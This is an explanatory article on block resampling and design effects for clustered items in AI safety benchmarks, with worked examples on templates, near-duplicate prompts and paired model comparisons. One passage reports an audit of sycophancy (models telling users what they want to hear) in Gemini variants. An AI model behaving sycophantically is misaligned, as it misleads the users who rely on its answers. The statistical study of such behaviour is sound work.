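# Block resampling for clustered items in AI safety benchmarks

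## What a benchmark score estimates, and what clustering changes

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks used to measure how often an AI model does something harmful. Each prompt or task, together with the model's score on it, is an item. The harm rate is the share of items on which the model responds harmfully. Benchmark authors rarely write every item from scratch. They fill the slots of a prompt pattern (a template) many times, take several items from one source document, or ask one person for a whole batch. Items with a common origin tend to be similar, so they usually carry less information than the same number of unrelated items. Block resampling is a family of statistical methods that treat each such group as a block (some method names keep the older word "cluster"). These methods keep each block's items together whenever they redraw or rearrange the data.

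Suppose a fairly typical benchmark has 500 harmful requests, ten from each of 50 templates, and two models answer every request once. Model A responds harmfully to 60 requests (12%) and model B to 45 (9%). Both respond harmfully to 35 of the same requests, A alone to another 25, and B alone to another 10. The question is whether the difference of three percentage points means that A is more dangerous.

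### Error bars and tests

The standard error of a score is the standard deviation the score would have if evaluators repeated the whole evaluation many times. For a harm rate p on n independent items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 1.45 percentage points for model A. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from 9.2% to 14.8%. Coverage is how often an interval built this way contains the true value over repeated samples, so a "95%" interval with 80% coverage is too narrow.

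A significance test calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models did not really differ. The difference is called significant if the p-value is below a threshold, usually 5%. The false-positive rate is how often this happens when the models do not differ, and a sound test keeps that rate at or below the threshold.

Resampling estimates the same quantities by repeated computation. The ordinary bootstrap draws 500 items with replacement from the original 500, recomputes the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the recomputed scores estimates the standard error. A permutation test randomly swaps the labels "A" and "B" item by item and recomputes the difference each time. The p-value is the share of rearrangements that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. In the example, swapping changes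 nothing on the 465 items where the models behaved alike, so the p-value depends only on the 25-to-10 split among the other 35 and is about 0.017.

That test uses the paired difference, model A's score minus model B's on the same item. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing whenever two models answer the same questions, because the same questions tend to be hard for both and taking the difference cancels that shared variation. Treating the two harm rates as independent gives a standard error of 1.94 points for their difference, and the interval includes zero. Pairing reduces the standard error to 1.18 points, and the interval runs from 0.7 to 5.3.

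So A looks worse. But every number so far assumes 500 independent items, and "if evaluators repeated the whole evaluation" has been left vague.

### Two targets

Repeating the evaluation could mean sending the same 500 requests again. Some answers would change, because language models usually sample their responses at random, and the score would estimate the model's behaviour on exactly these items. Repeating it could also mean rebuilding the benchmark with 50 new templates, new fillings and new responses. The score would then estimate behaviour on the wider population of requests that the benchmark represents, and its uncertainty would also include chance variation in which templates, documents or authors were selected.

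Miller takes the wider view. His framework supposes that evaluators drew the questions at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population", and the quantity of interest is the model's mean score over that population. The variance of the benchmark score then splits in two. With n independent items and R responses to each,

variance of the score = (variance between items + response variance / R) / n.

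Items vary because some requests are far more likely than others to get a harmful answer. Response variance is the random variation among answers to the same request. If the target is the score on the fixed benchmark, the between-item term disappears and only response variance / (nR) remains.

The gap between the two can be extreme. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the limiting case of a model that always succeeds on half the problems and always fails on the other half. It scores 50% on that benchmark every time, with no sampling noise, even though the items differ as much as possible. Likewise, if model A would give the same 60 harmful answers on every run, then 12% is its exact rate of harmful answers on these 500 requests and needs no error bar.

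Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the gap on 99 programming problems, which 16 models attempted five times under each of two prompts. When a model's 495 runs under one prompt were pooled and treated as independent trials, the median model's interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set. The factors of two need not carry over to refusals, because the study used coding problems at one low sampling temperature, but the direction of each error should, as long as items differ and responses vary. The fixed-benchmark interval also can't be estimated from a single run per item, because one run can't distinguish a request that always elicits harm from one that did so by chance. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per item are enough.

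The right target depends on the claim. Ye uses the fixed benchmark as the target for reports on a published test, audits of a fixed item bank, and comparisons of two models on the same problems. Wang (2025) is stricter in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, arguing that accounting for response randomness alone is enough only when the specific questions matter, as in a driving-theory test with a published question list, and that most evaluations aim to measure an underlying ability. For safety work, the stricter reading seems the better default, because "Model A is less safe" is a claim about requests nobody has written yet. A claim about the fixed benchmark, such as "Model A fails on more of these 500 requests", may be enough for a developer checking a patch against a list of known attacks.

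The unit being counted can be unclear. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports four flagged prompts out of 328. Treated as a rate per prompt, this result has an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the developers sampled five responses to each prompt, and users receive responses. The card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response from it.

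### When shared templates matter

If the target is the model's score on the fixed benchmark, shared templates do not matter. Given the requests, the model generates each response separately, so responses to two requests from the same template are no more dependent than any other two. Caching would break this, as would a provider changing the model partway through. Responses that share a template become dependent when the templates are also treated as randomly sampled.

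Economists have argued over the same point. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023) asked why researchers adjust for clustering by state but not by gender, when people of one gender may also have correlated outcomes. They answered that the decision depends on how researchers sampled the units and assigned treatments to them, and that correlation alone does not settle it. They put this most bluntly in their 2017 draft, which says that researchers should not adjust if neither the sampling nor the assignment is clustered, even if adjusting would change the standard error.

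For a benchmark, this means asking where the items came from:

- Someone wrote 50 templates out of the many they might have written, and filled each one ten times. This is clustered sampling, and the template is the block.
- Someone drew 500 requests at random from a large log of user traffic and afterwards sorted them by topic. Requests on one topic may well have similar scores, but the draw was not clustered, and an adjustment by topic would make the interval too wide.
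- Both models answered every item. Assignment is then not clustered. It would be if evaluators had run each template on only one of the models, and they would then have to adjust even for randomly drawn items.

Adjusting for clustering when it isn't needed can make the standard error much too large. Abadie and colleagues estimated the link between college attendance and earnings in US census data that covered every state. The ordinary standard error was 0.0012 and the state-clustered one was 0.0269, while their own estimator, which accounts for the full coverage of states, gave 0.0035.

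The target can also lie between these two. Suppose only 80 templates of the relevant kind exist and the benchmark uses 50. The survey-sampling formula in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) multiplies the between-template part of the variance by 1 − 50/80, or 0.375. If the benchmark uses all 80, that part is zero. When Qiu predicted how much a score's standard deviation grows as evaluators concentrate a test on fewer sources, leaving out such corrections put the predictions off by 13% to 35%. However, evaluators can't infer the total number of templates from the scores. Abadie and colleagues point out that information about whether the sampling was clustered has to come from outside the sample, which for a benchmark means its documentation or its authors.

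All of this assumes that the templates are roughly a random sample, which they rarely are. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, describe a benchmark as two-stage sampling: first concepts, then a phrasing for each concept. They accept that the concepts are sampled roughly independently, but not the phrasings, because one curator's phrasings resemble each other. They compared seven small open models' scores on the original wording of eight tasks with their scores on many rewordings. In 38 of 56 model-task pairs, the original score was systematically too high or too low, by up to 15 percentage points. Widening the interval does not remove this bias. Block methods can account for chance variation in which templates a writer produces, but not for the kinds of template that writer would never think of.

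### The design effect

Suppose, then, that the target is the wider population and the templates are blocks. How much precision does the dependence cost?

Suppose every item's score has variance σ², the scores of two different items in the same block have correlation r (the intra-block correlation), and the scores of items in different blocks are uncorrelated. Block g has m_g items, and the block sizes add up to n.

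The variance of the mean score is the sum of the covariances over all n² ordered pairs of items, divided by n². Three kinds of pair occur:

- Each item paired with itself contributes σ², for a total of nσ².
- Block g contains m_g(m_g − 1) ordered pairs of different items, and each contributes rσ².
- Pairs from different blocks contribute nothing.

Adding these up, and using the fact that the sizes sum to n,

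variance of the mean = (σ²/n) × [1 + r(Σm_g²/n − 1)].

The factor σ²/n is the variance the score would have if the items were independent. The square bracket is the design effect, the factor by which dependence multiplies that variance. When all blocks have the same size m, Σm_g²/n equals m and the bracket becomes 1 + (m − 1)r, the textbook form. Miller's clustered standard error has the same two parts but uses products of observed scores instead of an assumed r. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give the same precision.

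Kaur works the formula for two cases that fit the example. With m = 10 and r = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 500 requests are equivalent to about 263 independent ones. With m = 25 and the same r (20 templates instead of 50), it is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, and the 500 requests are equivalent to about 147. Even a correlation of 0.1 has a large effect because each item shares it with every other item in its block.

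Clustering multiplies standard errors by the square root of the design effect. If the paired differences in the example have r = 0.1, the interval for the gap between the models widens from 0.7 to 5.3 points to −0.2 to 6.2 points. Because it now includes zero, the evidence against model A no longer passes the usual significance test. With 25 requests per template, the interval would run from −1.3 to 7.3 points.

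Unequal blocks increase the design effect, and the common shortcut of using the mean block size understates it. Kaur's m is that mean, which is exact only for equal blocks. Suppose 40 of the templates have 5 requests each and the other 10 have 30 each. The total is still 500 and the mean is still 10, but Σm_g²/n is 20, so the design effect at r = 0.1 is 2.9, not 1.9.

The formula also shows that, for the same number of added requests, writing new templates raises the effective sample size more than refilling existing ones. Doubling the example to 1,000 requests by filling each of the 50 templates 20 times raises the effective sample size from 263 to only 345, and further fillings can never raise it above 50/0.1 = 500. Writing 50 more templates with ten requests each raises it to 526. At r = 1, every item in a block repeats the same information, so the effective sample size of a benchmark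 with equal blocks is its number of blocks. Real benchmarks can come close to this. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice with about 45 questions per underlying rule, the design effect is near 40.

The derivation uses the same r for every block, although one template may produce near-copies and another quite varied requests. An effective sample size describes variance, not the number of real trials, and Kaur warns that putting it into a binomial formula is only a first approximation.

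The correlation r also depends on the model, so a benchmark has no single value of r. A comparison of two models needs the r of the paired difference, which is how *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) defines the design effect. If a template makes both models fail equally, its effect cancels, and r can be near zero for the difference even when it is high for each model alone. If the template makes only model A fail, the differences within it all have the same sign and r is high. Even a tiny r can matter when blocks are very large. With the 14 subjects of the MMLU-Pro knowledge test as blocks, averaging 859 questions each, the median r between closely ranked models was 0.001, but the median design effect was still 1.88. By the sampling rule, though, that adjustment is warranted only if the 14 subjects represent others that the test left out.

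## Where safety test items share structure, and how strongly

How much clustering matters on a benchmark depends on the size of its blocks and on how strongly scores within them are correlated. The benchmark's paper usually gives the block sizes, or enough detail to work them out, but the correlation has to be measured from models' scores.

### Templates and rewordings

Templates can produce very large blocks. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests for social bias with multiple-choice questions about two people, one of whom belongs to a stereotyped group. Its 58,492 items come from 325 handwritten templates with slots for group labels or names. Each template produced between 8 and 200 items, with an average of 180. Even at an r of 0.1, the design effect is about 19, so the full set carries no more information than about 3,100 independent items.

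BBQ's blocks are also nested. Each template produces items in sets of four, because the context either does or doesn't contain the information needed to answer, and the question is either negative ("Who was forgetful?") or its opposite. Most of the stereotypes have at least two templates each, so the templates aren't entirely separate either. The number of templates is also a little uncertain. *BanglaBBQ* (Gomes, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the test to Bangladesh, reports 343 in the released files. An analyst should therefore count blocks in the data instead of copying the number from the BBQ paper.

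Items that share a template can have negatively correlated scores. Parrish and colleagues swap the order of the two people within each template. When the context doesn't settle the answer, a model that always picks the person named first will give the stereotyped answer in one order and the opposite answer in the other. The template's overall r averages these negatively correlated pairs with pairs whose scores agree.

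More recent safety benchmarks are smaller but have the same structure. *SameFact* (2026), which tests whether models respond differently to the same safety facts in different interfaces, has 43 template families. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests how well models defend people against AI-written social engineering, has only 20 scenario families, each with several variants.

In rewording, by contrast, the author starts from a finished request and varies how it is put. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) has 440 unsafe instructions, ten in each of 44 categories. It also applies 20 "linguistic mutations" to each instruction, such as uncommon dialects, technical terms and low-resource languages. This adds 8,800 items, so every original request appears in 21 versions. *AgentHarm* (2024), which measures whether AI agents carry out harmful multi-step tasks, has 110 base tasks and 330 variants. According to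 *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), each scenario has a detailed and a concise version, and each of those comes with or without a hint about which tool to use. The SORRY-Bench base set and the whole of AgentHarm therefore have 440 items each, but those items represent 440 distinct requests in SORRY-Bench and only 110 in AgentHarm.

A reworded request still tests more than an exact repeat would. SORRY-Bench found that models' compliance rates vary considerably from one type of rewording, or mutation, to another. Every request goes through every mutation, so the items form blocks by mutation as well as by request, which makes this a crossed design.

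### Documents, authors and suppliers

Some items share a source document. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents act when they face risks, derives all 1,249 of its items from 152 recorded agent runs.

Gomes and colleagues documented the origins of their items unusually well. Besides adapting BBQ's templates, they wrote 466 new ones, each with a link to a source and a verbatim quotation from it. The new templates cite 144 web pages, but unevenly. The 100 templates about marital status draw on 57 sources, while the 100 about age and political attitudes draw on 11, and one person wrote all of them. LLM assistants also helped draft the templates, so templates with different sources may still share habits of phrasing.

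In the age-and-politics category, 62 templates passed a check by native annotators, and each supplies 12 test items per language. Grouping the items by template gives 62 blocks, grouping by source gives at most 11, and grouping by author gives one. Gomes and colleagues resample templates, which accounts for dependence among the 12 items from one template but treats templates with the same source or author as independent. It's hard to say how much this matters. They point out that the 11 sources describe the general political background and not the individual stereotypes, so sharing a source may not make two templates give similar results. The effect of sharing an author is harder to judge, because the scores can't show how different the templates would have been if someone else had written them.

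A benchmark can also take its items from other benchmarks. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compiles 200 open-ended queries about chemical and biological hazards to see how usable a model's harmful answers are, with 84 from LabSafety Bench, 66 from the ProtocolQA part of LAB-Bench, and 50 from two parts of WMDP. Treating each source benchmark as a block would leave three blocks. Under the sampling rule from the previous section, this is necessary only if the claim extends to queries from other benchmarks.

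### Repeated responses to one prompt

When evaluators collect several responses to the same prompt, those responses differ only because of the model's randomness. Here r is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts rather than between responses to one prompt.

*ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office-assistant agents in simulated workspaces, measured a correlation (r) of 0.48 between repeated attempts at the same task in a pilot. At that correlation, five attempts at one task carry as much information about the wider population of tasks as 1.7 attempts at different tasks. More attempts at the same task could not raise this figure above 1/r, or about 2.1.

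Refusals may repeat even more reliably. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 responses per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, across several random seeds and temperatures. A single response matched the majority of the 20 on 92.5% of prompts, and three responses matched it on 95%. This supports taking about three responses to classify each prompt correctly, and it means the other 17 would add little to an estimate for new prompts. The exceptions are prompts where the model's responses vary. Kaur mentions an example from the Claude 2 model card, in which about half of the sampled responses went wrong in one of the four flagged cases.

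Errors are also correlated when a model judges the responses. Evaluators sometimes ask the judge to rate a response several times, hoping that the errors will average out. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared ten repeated ratings per item across 21 combinations of model and prompt. The correlation between ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Because this correlation is among items with the same true answer, it reflects mistakes that the judge repeats, which more ratings from the same judge won't remove.

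Prompts also repeat across models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audited sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in eight Gemini variants under three guardrail settings, using the same 350 prompts throughout. Its 8,830 responses have an r of 0.171 by prompt, which gives a design effect of 5.15 and an effective sample size of about 1,716. *The Granularity Gap* concludes that its published intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow. That factor applies to an average over all the responses. Results for one variant under one setting should need almost no correction, because each prompt appears about once, and shared prompts make paired comparisons between models more precise. The main differences between model generations remained significant in a test paired by prompt, with a p-value around 10⁻⁵³.

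### Measured correlations

Miller made early direct measurements in 2024. He computed standard errors for Anthropic models on three capability benchmarks, first treating the questions as independent and then treating related questions as blocks. The ratio of the second standard error to the first is the square root of the design effect. Squaring that ratio, subtracting 1, and dividing by the mean block size minus 1 gives a rough value of r.

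| Benchmark | What a block shares | Questions | Blocks | Clustered / naive standard error | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | a passage of text | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | a maths problem, in ten languages | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | a passage of text | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

The values for DROP and RACE-H are probably a little high, because their blocks vary in size.

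DROP and RACE-H are both reading-comprehension tests with several questions per passage, but correcting for clustering triples the standard error on DROP and barely changes it on RACE-H. DROP has more questions per passage, about 16 compared with 3, and the correlation between questions on the same passage is also six times higher. Knowing that items share a passage therefore doesn't tell an analyst how strongly they are correlated.

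How similar two items are in wording can differ from how strongly their scores are correlated. Two questions about the same RACE-H passage share a long text, but their scores are almost unrelated. The Chinese and Bengali versions of an MGSM problem share almost no words, but their scores are clearly correlated, presumably because a hard problem stays hard in translation.

Those ratios are for one model's score. For comparisons between models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* measured r for the paired difference on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For each of the nine pairs of neighbours among the top ten models, it calculated how many questions a benchmark would need for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size. A pair is "unresolved" if that number is larger than 12,032. Four of the nine pairs are unresolved when questions are treated as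 independent, and six are when subjects are treated as blocks.

The average correlation is tiny, as the previous section noted, but two pairs are far from average:

- The models in fourth and fifth place are 6.6 points apart. Their r is 0.036, which with 859 questions per subject gives a design effect of 31.5. The required number of questions rises from 432 to 13,621.
- The models in fifth and sixth place are 1.9 points apart, with an r of 0.0067. The required number rises from 5,786 to 39,009.

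In both cases the gap between the models comes mostly from particular subjects.

"Unresolved" is a stricter standard than "not significant", and only one of the two pairs remains significant when these numbers are converted back into test statistics. After the correction, the larger gap is still about 2.6 standard errors from zero, above both the usual threshold of 1.96 and the slightly higher one appropriate for 14 blocks. The smaller gap drops from 4.0 standard errors to about 1.6, below both thresholds.

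The count of six unresolved pairs also depends on how the questions are grouped. Splitting each subject in half leaves five pairs unresolved, and random groups leave four, the same as with no correction. Grouping the questions into four levels of difficulty leaves all nine unresolved, but this result deserves less weight because the difficulty levels come from the same ten models' scores, and sorting by scores builds in some correlation.

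### Near-copies, and why counting them isn't enough

Some benchmarks contain near-identical items without any documented template. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared every pair of prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. They called a prompt unique if its similarity to every other prompt was below a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Even at 0.95, which counts only closer matches as copies, less than 55% of AdvBench prompts were unique. HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, had far fewer near-copies. At 0.85, 84% of its prompts were unique, compared with 96.5% of its GSM8K sample.

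The number of blocks can't be worked out from these percentages alone. If 11% of AdvBench is unique, about 460 prompts have at least one near-copy. The benchmark would contain about 290 distinct requests if those prompts came in pairs, but only 58 if they were all linked in a single chain of near-copies. Golchin and Wetter argue that one response per group is enough to test a model on that intent, which assumes an r of 1. That may be a reasonable assumption for prompts this similar, but it infers similar scores from similar text, and the differences between SORRY-Bench's mutations are a reason to check it.

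Jin and colleagues published the group sizes for FUSE, so readers can see what a count of groups leaves out. They compared the 200 queries by their shared short strings of characters and grouped those with a similarity above 0.80. All the near-copies were among the 66 ProtocolQA queries, probably because questions about one laboratory protocol repeat its text. Those 66 form 28 groups: one each of 12, 9, 7 and 4 queries, four of 3, two of 2, and 18 single queries. With the 134 queries from the other suppliers, that makes 162 groups. Jin and colleagues take 162 as the effective number of queries and conclude that an interval based on 200 is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11.

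That is too optimistic if near-copies really do get the same score. A plain average over 200 queries gives the group of 12 twelve times the weight of a single query, so one chance result in that group moves the average twelve times as far. The design effect captures this through the squares of the block sizes:

144 + 81 + 49 + 16 + (4 × 9) + (2 × 4) + 152 = 486,

where the 152 are the single queries. With r = 1 the effective sample size is 200²/486, or about 82, and the interval is too narrow by a factor of 1.56.

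When groups differ in size, the number of groups always overstates the effective sample size at r = 1. FUSE has 162 groups, which would be the correct effective sample size if r were about 0.16. If r were 0.5, the effective sample size would be 117. Questions about one protocol could well be as weakly correlated as questions about one RACE-H passage, in which case even 162 would be too low, but checking this requires the scores. Jin and colleagues also report estimates that weight every group equally, for which the effective sample size at r = 1 is 162. These estimates measure a slightly different quantity, the average over distinct topics rather than over queries.

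### When the finding survives

A result can hold even when items are strongly dependent. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) contains prompts for image generators that look harmless to most people but have an offensive meaning in one part of the world. Jang and colleagues generated 10,709 prompts from 1,452 documented harm descriptions (a gesture, a number code, a religious symbol), about seven per description. A model judge rated the prompts 0.82 points more harmful on a 0–10 scale when it had background knowledge of the region. When they averaged the ratings within 1,410 groups of prompts that shared a rationale and analysed the group averages, the difference was 0.80 (interval 0.74 to 0.86).

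Prompts in the same group were strongly correlated. The published effect sizes (the mean difference divided by its standard deviation) are 0.62 for single prompts and 0.67 for groups, which means that group averages vary about 90% as much as single prompts do. Averaging seven or eight independent prompts would have reduced the standard deviation by nearly two-thirds. The implied within-group correlation, r, is about 0.8, and the proper interval is about two and a half times as wide as the naive one. The finding survived because the difference was much larger than either interval. The finding in AURA-Eval also survived. All 20 models acted unsafely more often when a scenario offered no safe way to finish the task, and AURA-Eval resampled whole source runs and still found that every interval excluded zero.

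Jang and colleagues also used the same CuRSE-Bench data to test the difference separately for each of 60 combinations of region and type of harm. Treating prompts as independent gave a significant increase in 42 combinations, but treating the group as the unit gave one in only 23. The combinations that lost significance were those with few groups, and none of the 37 without a significant increase showed a significant decrease.

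## How item-level resampling understates uncertainty

Item-level resampling wrongly treats every CuRSE-Bench prompt as independent. The ordinary bootstrap and permutation test handle items one at a time, so they remove the dependence between items that they should reproduce.

### What one-at-a-time draws leave out

Take the benchmark of 500 requests from 50 templates, and suppose that model A responds harmfully to all ten requests from one template. If the author had never thought of that template, all ten harmful responses would be missing together. A bootstrap should imitate this kind of variation, but the item-level version can't:

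1. Each draw picks any of the 500 requests with equal probability, whatever the earlier draws picked.
2. Two draws are therefore independent, even when both happen to land on the same template.
3. The variance of the resampled mean is a sum of covariances over pairs of draws. Only the pairs that match a draw with itself contribute, and together they give σ²/n.

The item-level bootstrap leaves out the other part of the design effect, r(Σm_g²/n − 1). It gives a standard error of 1.45 points for model A's harm rate whether r is 0 or 1, and the template with ten harmful responses is missing from only about one resample in 24,000.

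Replacing the textbook formula with a bootstrap therefore doesn't solve the problem, because, as Miller points out, clustered questions violate the independence assumption behind both. *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data* (2013) describes a variant that gives items random weights instead of redrawing them, but this doesn't help either. If each observation is weighted independently, two observations of the same user can move in opposite directions, and the estimated variance is again too small.

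The permutation test loses the dependence in a similar way. The paired difference D_i is 1 if only A is harmful on item i, −1 if only B is, and 0 if they behave alike. Swapping the labels on an item reverses the sign of D_i. Because the test reverses signs independently, the product D_iD_j for two different items keeps its sign in half of the rearrangements and reverses it in the other half, so it averages zero. The variance of the total across rearrangements is therefore ΣD_i². If differences within a template tend to have the same sign, the true variance also includes a positive term for every pair of items in that template.

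In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) deliberately shuffled each model's results across prompts to see how similar the prompts would look if nothing connected them. On all four benchmarks they studied, the real results had more structure than the shuffled ones. This doesn't prove that the items came in blocks, because prompts that are easy for every model also have similar results, even if they were drawn independently.

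### The false-positive rate

Suppose the two models do not differ. A test at the 5% level divides the observed gap by its standard error and reports a difference if the ratio is beyond ±1.96. With the item-level standard error, which is too small by a factor of √(design effect), the ratio has a standard deviation of √(design effect) instead of 1. If there are enough blocks for the ratio to be roughly normal,

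false-positive rate = 2[1 − Φ(1.96/√(design effect))],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Design effect | Equal blocks that produce it | False-positive rate of a "5%" test |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | independent items | 5% |
| 1.9 | 10 items, r = 0.1 | 16% |
| 3.4 | 25 items, r = 0.1 | 29% |
| 3.7 | 10 items, r = 0.3 | 31% |
| 10.9 | 100 items, r = 0.1 | 55% |

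The design effect here is the one for the paired difference. The item-level sign-flip test has the same large-sample false-positive rates, because the standard deviation of its rearrangements is the item-level standard error. Item-level confidence intervals miss the true value equally often. At a design effect of 1.9, a nominal 95% interval covers the true value about 84% of the time.

Dependence between items causes item-level tests to understate uncertainty, and the same tests work well without it. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* checked five paired tests, including a bootstrap, on simulated benchmarks of 500 independent items. All five had false-positive rates within 1.1 percentage points of 5%.

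Treating observations as independent understates uncertainty much more for repeated ratings by a model judge than for the templates. In the median setting of *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, doing so with ten ratings makes the standard error about 2.7 times too small, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of 47%.

### Why more items don't help

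The false-positive rate depends on the number of items only through the design effect, so a larger benchmark can have a higher rate. With 50 templates and r = 0.1, the rate is 16% with 10 fillings per template, 25% with 20, and 55% with 100. Going from 10 fillings to 100 shrinks the item-level standard error by a factor of 3.2, but the true standard error by a factor of only 1.3.

MacKinnon (2016), in *Inference with Large Clustered Datasets*, found the same pattern in US survey data on earnings. Information grew much more slowly than the sample size, and conclusions became less reliable as the dataset grew, even when correlations within clusters were very small. The number and size of clusters also matter when the total sample size is fixed. In simulations from *Bayesian multilevel multivariate logistic regression for superiority decision-making under observable treatment heterogeneity*,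 analyses that ignored clustering gave more false positives with 10 clusters of 100 people than with 100 clusters of 10.

Writing new templates makes the estimate more precise but doesn't fix the item-level test. With ten items per template and r = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 whether there are 50 templates or 5,000, so the false-positive rate stays at 16% and the analyst has to change the method to bring it back to 5%.

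Medical trials show how much apparent precision can exceed what the data can support. In *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011) considered a trial of breastfeeding support in a region with only 40 midwifery teams, 20 for each arm. The trial aimed to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%. At an r of 0.07, it could not have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, however many mothers each team included. The smallest rise it could detect with that probability was about 12 percentage points.

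The same limit applies to a single proportion, such as a harm rate. According to *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials*, 14 clusters with r = 0.15 can't reduce the margin of error to 10 points, however large the clusters are. With 100 observations per cluster and a rate near 50%, the item-level formula would give a margin of 2.6 points.

### An example with eight templates

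In a small example benchmark, two models answer 80 items, ten from each of eight templates. Within each template, the same model does better on every item where their results differ.

| Template | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A harmful | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Only B harmful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Net count | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 12 |

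Model A's harm rate is 15 percentage points (12/80) higher than B's. The item-level sign-flip test excludes the 62 items where the models behave alike and treats the other 18 as fair coin tosses. For yes-or-no scores, it is identical to the exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired outcomes. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the calculation, which doubles the probability of getting 3 or fewer heads in 18 tosses.

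p = 2 × (1 + 18 + 153 + 816)/2¹⁸ = 0.0075.

That result is weaker evidence against model A than it looks, because the 18 disagreements aren't much like 18 independent coin tosses. If each one went either way at random, the six in template 1, the five in template 2 and the four in template 3 would be unanimous within each group in only one rearrangement out of 4,096. The item-level test therefore compares the real data with rearrangements that almost all lack this agreement within templates.

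Item-level resampling counts only the squared differences, which add up to 18. It leaves out the products of the differences for pairs of items in the same template, which add 30 for template 1 (6 × 5 ordered pairs), 20 for template 2 and 12 for template 3. Including them raises the variance of the net count to 80, for a design effect of about 4.4. This estimate is rough because it comes from eight templates, but it is well above 1.

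Suppose the models don't differ overall, and each template's disagreements, as a group, are equally likely to favour A or B. Six templates have disagreements, so there are 2⁶ = 64 equally likely outcomes. The item-level p-value is below 5% in 18 of them, so the test's false-positive rate on data like these is 28%.

This happens even though the exact test is usually too conservative. Fagerland and colleagues found that its false-positive rate averaged only 2% across 9,595 scenarios with independent pairs, and they advise against it for that reason. The "mid-p" version they prefer subtracts the probability of the exact split observed, which gives an even smaller p-value here, 0.0044. A test that keeps each template's items together gives 0.25, as the next section shows.

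An analyst can easily run an item-level analysis without noticing. The paired comparison function in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a Python library for comparing language models, offers an item-level sign-flip test, an item-level bootstrap and McNemar's test. The library can resample whole clusters, but only through a separate function for intervals.

Medical researchers have faced the same problem. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* compared patients' answers to several questions with their relatives' answers. Because each patient–relative pair contributed several comparisons, the analysis used an adjusted McNemar test that first adds up the disagreements within each pair.

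### What pairing cancels

A template's difficulty cancels from the paired difference if it is the same for both models. A simple model of the scores shows what is left when it isn't. For an item from some template, write

A's score = A's mean + t + u + a + e_A
B's score = B's mean + t + u + b + e_B.

Here t is the template's effect on both models, and u is the item's own effect on both. The terms a and b are the template's additional effects on one model only, known as a template-by-model interaction. The e terms are everything left over, including the randomness of responses. Subtracting gives

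paired difference = difference in means + (a − b) + (e_A − e_B).

Both shared effects cancel. If all these effects are independent, with variances V_t, V_u, V_a and V_e that are the same for both models, then

r for one model's scores = (V_t + V_a)/(V_t + V_u + V_a + V_e)
r for the paired difference = V_a/(V_a + V_e).

So the dependence in a comparison comes entirely from the interaction. The three cases below assume ten items per template and use made-up variances, written as percentages of the variance of one model's scores.

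| Templates | V_t | V_u | V_a | V_e | r, one model | r, paired difference | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equally hard for both models | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 0.30 | 0 | 5% |
| slightly harder for one | 30 | 20 | 5 | 45 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 16% |
| much harder for one | 5 | 45 | 15 | 35 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 31% |

In the first case, item-level resampling works for the comparison, though it would be badly wrong for either model's harm rate. In the last case, the paired differences are more strongly correlated within clusters than the scores are, because pairing removes the variation between single items and leaves the interaction. A low r for each model separately therefore doesn't guarantee that item-level resampling is safe for the comparison. Pairing doesn't improve the error bar on a single harm rate, since t stays in the score.

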